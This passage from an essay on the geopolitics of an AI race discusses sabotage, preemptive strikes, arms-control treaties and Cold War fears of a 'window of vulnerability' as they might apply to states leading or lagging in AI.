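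Sabotage would slow the leader down. In 2024 an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance apparently disrupted colleagues' training runs for months. Pimpale thinks a government could do much better, and that combining several kinds of cyberattack might delay the leader by some months. Such a delay would erase a six-month lead but barely reduce a five-year one. Sabotage can also make theft harder, since a spy who damages a laboratory's computers may lose access to its secrets.

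Delaney estimates a 25 per cent chance that China would attack and the United States would back down, slowing American AI by at least six months. He multiplies three probabilities: 70 per cent that China expects American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, 60 per cent that China then attacks, and 60 per cent that the United States gives way. The possible attacks range from hacking and cutting cables to missile strikes on data centres. A missile strike would be extremely dangerous, because the target country can't tell whether an incoming missile carries a nuclear warhead. Many American data centres are in northern Virginia, so an attack on them could look like an attempt to kill government leaders in Washington. By the time the laggard was frightened enough to take that risk, it might be too late, because the leader could run its existing models with few data centres and might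 already have deployed its new weapons.

Treaties are a safer response, but they take a long time to negotiate. The United States and the Soviet Union began the START talks in 1982 and signed the treaty in 1991. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) describes how Soviet negotiators tried to limit the Reagan administration's build-up by defining stability as mutual vulnerability. A state that was behind in AI would also aim to limit its rival's build-up.

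The laggard would also be in a weak bargaining position. Pimpale expects the leader to bargain over the advantage it hopes to have in a few years, so a laggard only slightly behind might have to give up minerals, access to its markets or claims in space. A leader that kept pulling ahead could later break the agreement. To make its promise credible, it might deposit older missile designs or an AI model with a third party, which would hand them to the laggard if the leader cheated. Delaney suggests training the leader's AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, though the leader may not want to restrict itself that much.

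Inspectors could count interceptors more easily than they could check AI. In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are so alike that inspectors would have to see a country's commercial and military secrets.

### When leaders only believe a window is coming

Mueller argues that leaders of a state that is behind in AI may attack a rival's laboratories or data centres first if they expect the rival to be able to disarm them soon. In his view, they may do so even if the threat is imaginary, because beliefs matter more than real capabilities. He suggests they may think like Japan's leaders in 1941, who started a disastrous war because the alternative seemed worse.

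Pruet and colleagues similarly argue that a state has less reason to attack if it believes it can still respond, and more if it fears an imminent disadvantage. If AI's military benefits arrive gradually, the state that is behind loses more by attacking than by waiting, but if they arrive suddenly, attacking may look like the smaller risk.

Both superpowers acted on such fears in the Cold War. In the late 1970s, many Americans believed that new Soviet missiles had opened a "window of vulnerability". *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) recounts that the United States launched a massive military build-up, largely in reaction to the Soviet programme. In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, began Operation RYaN, a major effort to detect preparations for a surprise American nuclear attack, according to the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA). Neither side attacked,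 but the fear was expensive and made relations more dangerous.

Mueller does not expect AI to make a major war likely. Leaders usually avoid risks they know are large, and the harm from a war between nuclear powers is obvious. He worries more about small, deniable attacks, which seem to carry little risk but can escalate. He advises the leading country not to exaggerate how much its AI will change the military balance, but the US government has limited control over that message. AI companies talk about the technology far more than officials do, and bold predictions help them attract investment.
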